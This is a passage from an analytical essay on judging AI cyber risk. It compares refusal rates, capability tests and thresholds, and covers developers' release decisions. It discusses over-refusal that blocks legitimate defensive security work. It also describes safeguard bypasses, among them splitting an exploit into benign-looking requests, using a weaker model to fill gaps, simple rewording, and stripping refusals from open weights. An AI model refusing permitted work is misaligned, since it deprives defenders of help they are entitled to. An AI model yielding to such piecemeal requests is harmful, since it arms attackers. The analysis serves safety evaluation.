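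However, an unweighted refusal rate also involves a judgement, because it makes all the weights equal, and hardly anyone would defend that choice if they had to state it. Explicit weights can at least be criticised and changed. If one model looks more dangerous than another under every plausible set of weights, disagreement about the weights doesn't affect the ranking; otherwise, readers learn that the ranking depends on them.

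Other fields also rely on expert estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses them for the risks of nuclear power plants. But in a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's approach, one reader objected that cyberattacks are very different from nuclear accidents. The reply was that cyber risk is "very messy" but not impossible to model.

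A few extreme cases can dominate an average. In the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, the final phase of an attack cost an average of $525,000, but $16,500 when SolarWinds is excluded. Those are attackers' costs, but victims' losses probably vary at least as much. Murray and colleagues expect rare catastrophes to contribute a substantial share of expected harm, and doubt that experts can intuitively account for them when estimating an average.

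An average can also hide differences that matter to decision-makers. A guaranteed loss of $100 million and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected value, but a government might tolerate only the first. One answer is to set a separate limit for the worst outcomes. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI defines catastrophic misuse as causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. In its survey, GovAI similarly asks for the probability of a $10 billion worm as well as expected annual damage. A separate limit keeps the probability of a catastrophe visible, though it doesn't make that probability easier to estimate.

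Success on a benchmark may also not predict success against real targets. This seems to me the most serious objection to SaferAI's numbers, because some of the links between benchmarks and attacks are very weak.

None of the exercises tests social engineering. For lack of a better measure, the ransomware model uses Cybench's cryptography tasks as an indicator of how much victims pay, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that payments are probably not closely related to either benchmark. They also report that experts doubted whether skill at such tasks would help an attacker move through a company network, where the main obstacle is how the network is divided.

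The reader who objected to the nuclear comparison suspected it would be better to skip the benchmarks, describe the AI model to the experts and ask them directly about the outcome. The reply was that SaferAI is adding other evidence, including tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents. Uplift trials would measure some of the inputs more directly, but nobody can run a realistic trial with state-backed spies. Trials also can't test models that don't exist yet, whereas experts can guess what a higher benchmark score would mean.

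The inputs go out of date quickly too. SaferAI's "state of the art" dates from October 2025. According to Help Net Security, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cyber capability, then revised it to 4.7 months three months later.

Finally, a precise result can depend on weak inputs. The $102 million in the ransomware example uses an average ransom of $550,000. The researchers got this by multiplying a survey figure of $106,000 by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey, though another source gave a similar average for firms of all sizes. The two higher estimates of attempts per year, 350 and 400, assume that 10% of attacks succeed, but the model uses 6.4%, which would have raised them to about 550 and 625.

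Uncertain estimates are usually given as ranges, and SaferAI's ranges are wide. Its highest figure for ransomware with 2025's AI is about 200 times the lowest, which should discourage readers from relying on the most likely value. But the same estimators produced both the ranges and the best guesses. Some of the human experts seemed consistently overconfident or underconfident, and Claude was generally more certain than the experts were. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they publish so that experts can identify the inputs they disagree about.

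Sensitivity checks show which inputs matter most by varying them one at a time or measuring how much each adds to the uncertainty. In SaferAI's models, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all added similar amounts, so better data on any one of them would still leave a wide range of estimates.

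## Refusal figures and capability thresholds in release decisions

Before releasing a model, developers ask how much harm it could do with its safeguards off, and how well the safeguards would hold against people trying to get past them. They seldom estimate expected losses in dollars.

A refusal rate bears only on how well the safeguards hold. It also covers just one of them, the model's own training, and leaves out filters, account checks and monitoring. Refusals actually get in the way of measuring what a model could do, because a model that declines a task scores the same as one that can't do it. Evaluators therefore use "helpful-only" versions, which lack refusal training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested several versions of the model, some of them helpful-only, and judged many dangerous abilities by whichever version scored highest.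 (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests.)

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how much capability a refusal can hide. In two simulated campaigns to manipulate public opinion, the helpful-only version met 59.5% and 42.1% of the criteria for success. The fully trained version met almost none because it generally refused from the start, so testing only that version would not have shown what an attacker could get from a successful jailbreak.

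### What system cards report for coding agents

The Mythos Preview card, published in April 2026, also covers malicious use of Claude Code. Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious requests and succeeded at 92.75% of requests that were benign or "dual-use", meaning useful to attackers and defenders alike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94% of the malicious requests and succeeded at 97.47% of the benign and dual-use ones. Mythos Preview therefore let through about a sixth as many malicious requests, but it failed on nearly three times as many legitimate ones.

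Part of the gap in refusals comes from a harder test. Anthropic added 12 harder malicious requests, and the older models didn't reliably refuse the new ones that asked for ransomware. Their scores were therefore lower than in earlier cards, although the models hadn't changed.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) describes the test in more detail. It has 61 malicious requests, for things such as malware and covert monitoring software, and 61 dual-use or benign ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. The model receives each request ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests, compared with 76.60% for Sonnet 4.6, but its success rate on legitimate requests was lower, at 91.55% against 97.33%. In a separate test in which the models operated a computer, they refused nearly the same share of the 112 harmful tasks (84.68% for Sonnet 5 and 84.82%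 for Sonnet 4.6).

Small differences in these figures mean little. Always complying with one of the 61 malicious requests lowers a model's refusal rate by 1.6 percentage points, however often the evaluator repeats each request.

The figures also differ between cards. Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate was 80.94% in April and 76.60% in June, and Mythos Preview's success rate on legitimate requests fell from 92.75% to 89.16%. In April, Sonnet 4.6 was given an added reminder to consider whether each file was malicious, which the June test apparently left out. The reminder can't explain the change for Mythos Preview, which didn't have one in April. Anthropic attributes the differences to updates to the evaluation, so comparisons are safest within a single card.

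The June card also reports tests of what the models can do with their safeguards off. In one test, each model had 250 attempts to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into an exploit that could copy a secret file. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Success on dual-use and benign requests | Working Firefox exploits, safeguards off |
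|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% | 0% |

Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Sonnet 5 wrote a working exploit, although Sonnet 4.6 refused least often of the four models and so would rank as the most dangerous by that measure. Mythos 5 refused only about two percentage points less often than Sonnet 5, but 221 of its 250 attempts produced a working exploit.

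Capability tests can also rank the same models differently. Sonnet 5 got partial control of the browser in 13.2% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Sonnet 4.6. But on CyberGym, Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

Neither the April card nor the June card includes grades for what the models produced in the Claude Code test when they did not refuse. If every model had the same 610 malicious runs as Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 failed to refuse in about 59 and Sonnet 4.6 in about 143. Those runs could have produced working ransomware or a few useless lines. Mythos 5 is much better at writing exploits, so its 59 runs might be more useful to an attacker than Sonnet 4.6's 143, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

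Refusal figures that cover many subjects can change for reasons unrelated to code. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests across 16 subjects, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give a dose but then explained how to inject more safely.

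### Over-refusal and its cost to defenders

Defenders often need the same help as attackers. For example, they write exploits to test their own networks and search their own programs for exploitable flaws.

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) introduced the "false refusal rate" to measure how often models wrongly refuse borderline security requests. Many models at the time could help with such requests while still rejecting most unsafe ones.

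A few percentage points of over-refusal can mean many failures, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose a service receives 1,000 malicious requests and 100,000 legitimate security requests. At Sonnet 4.6's April rates, it would let through about 191 malicious requests and fail on 2,530 legitimate ones. At Mythos Preview's rates, it would let through 33 and fail on 7,250. The service would fail on about 30 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious request it refused.

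This mix of requests is invented, and some of the failures may not be refusals. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile also depends on how much damage the 158 additional malicious outputs would have done.

The trade-off between refusing malicious requests and completing legitimate ones varies between models. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on both, and Mythos 5 succeeded at 99.64% of the legitimate requests.

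Published over-refusal rates can also miss much of the blocking that users encounter. Anthropic's September card reports that Fable 5 declined 0.01% of benign requests on sensitive subjects without a system prompt, and 0.59% with the prompt used in the company's app. These tests left out the filters that screen requests in the released product. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that roughly 5% of a user's ordinary queries trigger the model's safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and AI research. This estimate is rough and covers a different mix of requests, but it suggests that most of the inconvenience comes from the filters rather than the model's own refusals.

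Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin". When it launched Fable 5, the company admitted in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

The filters sort cyber requests by how likely each is to do harm. Sonnet 5's filters block prohibited uses, which have almost no benign purpose, and "high-risk dual-use" requests, such as writing an exploit. They allow ordinary dual-use requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities. With these filters on, Sonnet 5 scored 0 on the Firefox test, on CyberGym and on a third exploit test. The filters would also block a defender who wants to write an exploit, although security professionals can apply for an exemption.

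Anthropic decided what Fable 5.1's filters should block partly by who is likely to benefit. The filters let users search a program's source code for vulnerabilities, since defenders usually have the source code. They block the same search in compiled programs, a technique attackers use more often than defenders do. This could also block a company from checking software it bought from a supplier. Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive coding work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

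The best argument for broad filters is that without them the model may not be released at all. thezvi argues that the public was never going to get an unfiltered Mythos model. Requests that Fable 5's filters block go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and a user who gets it 5% of the time is still better off than one who always gets it. This argument is persuasive for most programmers but less so for security defenders, because the blocked requests may be the ones for which they wanted the stronger model.

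### Developers' cyber thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires the developer to strengthen safeguards or withhold release. OpenAI sets its thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), Google DeepMind in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) and Anthropic, for cyberattacks, in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

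| Developer | Lower cyber threshold | Higher cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
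| Anthropic | Tier 1: gives meaningful technical help with known techniques, but still needs people to complete large operations | Tier 2: conducts operations completely autonomously, develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its access |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1: gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale | None |

None of these definitions mentions refusals. They also rely heavily on judgement about what counts as "novel" or "severe". In its September card, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 because it had not yet seen novel offensive capability, although the model wrote working Firefox exploits in 245 of 250 attempts. The company still blocked potentially harmful cyber requests in the public version because the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

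Reaching a capability threshold does not necessarily prevent a release. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level. In OpenAI's tests, the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench and, on its own, found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems. These results are evidence of what the model can do, and a high refusal rate would not have weakened that evidence.

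Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models. Signatories define their own risk tiers, including at least one that the model being assessed has not reached. They should go ahead with the model only if they judge its risk acceptable after allowing for errors in the tests and weaknesses in the safeguards. Anthropic says in its September card that it complies with the code and with California's law on advanced AI through its Frontier Compliance Framework.

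The code therefore concerns the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do without them. A model could cross a company's threshold and still be acceptable under the code if its safeguards were good enough. But each signatory decides what is acceptable, so two of them could reach different decisions about similar models.

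### Tests on simulated networks

Evaluators can test for these abilities on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into step by step. Such a test matches the wording of the thresholds more closely than a test of single programs does, because the model has to plan an attack and recover from its mistakes.

"The Last Ones", a range built by AISI, simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI cautions that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model is not penalized for setting off an alert.

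AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) is an example of a functional test informing a rating. Both OpenAI models compromised the network unaided in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. AISI concludes that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

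That conclusion seems reasonable, because OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to well-defended targets and new kinds of attack. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The safeguards were off, so the test shows what the released models could do for an attacker if their safeguards failed, but not how often they would help one with safeguards on. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so an attacker who got past the safeguards could afford to try many targets.

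A model rated Critical may still be unable to break into some systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and the rate on hard ones rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved a challenge in the highest category, "Elite".

### Withholding Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5

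Mythos Preview had the highest refusal rate of the three models in the April test of Claude Code, and it was the only one Anthropic withheld from the public, mainly because it could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers with little human help. It also solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic used, on every attempt, so that benchmark could no longer measure improvement.

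Outside testers reported that the model failed to complete a cyber range simulating industrial equipment and that it found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date isolated environment.

Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. It monitored their use but did not block cyber requests, because their defensive work required them. Its main safeguard was therefore choosing who could use the model.

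According to the card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on catastrophic risk, did not require the company to withhold the model. The card's assessment under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking by users. The policy's threshold system had little to do with this decision, which is one of the clearest cases of a company withholding a model because of its capabilities.

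Commentators mostly approved. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called it "exactly the kind of public-spirited process that one would hope" for. But developers of similarly capable models did not all make the same decision. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos. Yet outside researchers such as Ahmed and colleagues were able to use GPT-5.5 to write malware samples for their tests.

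On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its next model of this class in two forms. Selected partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, which is the same model with much stronger safeguards. SC Media describes two-stage filters. The first stage checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the second makes the final decision about anything the first flags. Anthropic had not found a way to make the model worse at hacking without weakening its other abilities, and released it because it trusted the safeguards.

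Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that soon after the release, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

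Anthropic then asked eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the same demonstration, and all of them could. The Amazon result was a failure of the safeguards, and an attack success rate would count it as one, but the uplift was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

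Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The change therefore inconvenienced legitimate users to close a gap that, by the company's own account, had given attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

After this episode, Anthropic published a proposed scale for jailbreak severity. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. Scores run from CJS-0 to CJS-4, as IT Brief reports. The scale is weighted by harm, but it rates jailbreaks, not individual programs. The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on the first criterion.

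For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also tested safeguards by whether an attack achieved its goal. An AI attacker without refusal training can send up to 400 requests to the protected model, and it can start again from an earlier point when a filter blocks it. Each task has a harmful goal, such as encrypting a victim's folder or copying data out, and an automated check determines whether the attacker achieved it. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. This kind of test measures functional harm with the safeguards on, which is much closer to the risk of a release than a refusal rate or a capability score alone.

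Human testers found weaknesses that a refusal count would have missed. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known exploits, and never got a working one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, though, they collected useful pieces through requests that each looked defensive or educational, so Fable 5.1's answers would have looked acceptable if scored one at a time. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1's help, but does not report this as a test result.

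### What should trigger action

Some people would restrict a model for its capability alone. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi makes this kind of case for withholding Mythos Preview, arguing that releasing it would have given anyone with a credit card exploits for nearly all major software. Developers can measure capability before release, and the measurement doesn't depend on safeguards that someone may later break. The measurement may also be too low, since Mythos Preview's results in outside tests were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

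The main difficulty is that the same capability helps defenders. A strict capability threshold would also have kept Fable 5 from the public, even though its filters pass most cyber requests to a weaker model. Programmers and scientists would have lost a better model because of hacking skills that few of them could have used.

A second position is to act only on demonstrated uplift. This avoids penalising a model for supplying what attackers already have, a strong argument in cases like the Amazon bypass. Google DeepMind words its threshold in terms of uplift, and Anthropic says it scales its safeguards partly to what a model adds beyond other widely used models and tools.

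Each release changes the baseline for judging the next one. If ten successive models each make attackers 10% more effective than the one before, no single release adds much, but together they make attackers about 2.6 times as effective. Competing developers could each point to the other's latest model and conclude that their own adds almost nothing. Measuring against what was available on a fixed date would avoid this, but it would also attribute to a new model help that attackers could now get elsewhere.

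Demonstrating uplift takes time too. RAND's trial with chatbots took several months, and coding agents soon made the results outdated. A developer that waited for a convincing trial might get the answer only after the model was in wide use.

The remaining option is to judge the harm that is left after safeguards, as the EU code does and as a safety case is meant to do. This comes closest to measuring the harm a release would cause. It accounts for filters, vetting and monitoring, and it can explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 in June. Under this approach, refusal rates are evidence about one of several safeguards.

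The harm left after safeguards is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because attackers keep looking for new ways around the safeguards. Seventy-four hours of testing is little compared with the time thousands of users could spend looking. In the biology audit by Quan and colleagues, GPT-5 refused nearly every request, but no longer did so once the requests were reworded in simple ways. Even if safeguards look excellent, a model's capability still determines how bad a failure would be. A developer could therefore reasonably demand much stronger evidence about GPT-6 Astra's safeguards than about Sonnet 5's, whatever their refusal rates.

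Open weights make this approach much less useful. Anyone can download such a model, run it without the developer's filters and train its refusals away. The Qwen2.5-Coder model that refused all of Carleo and colleagues' requests mostly succeeded at them once its refusals were removed. A refusal rate measured at release is therefore a poor guide even to how well the safeguards will hold, and the developer can't recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. For open weights, the harm left after safeguards is close to the harm the model could do without any, so capability seems the better basis for release decisions.

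The best argument for releasing open weights anyway is that one more model may provide little uplift if models of similar ability are already available. Defenders would also gain a tool they can run privately without anyone blocking their work. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models in cyber ability by less than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. It cautions that this doesn't predict whether they will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they catch up within months, withholding a closed model gives defenders only that long to fix the flaws it can find.
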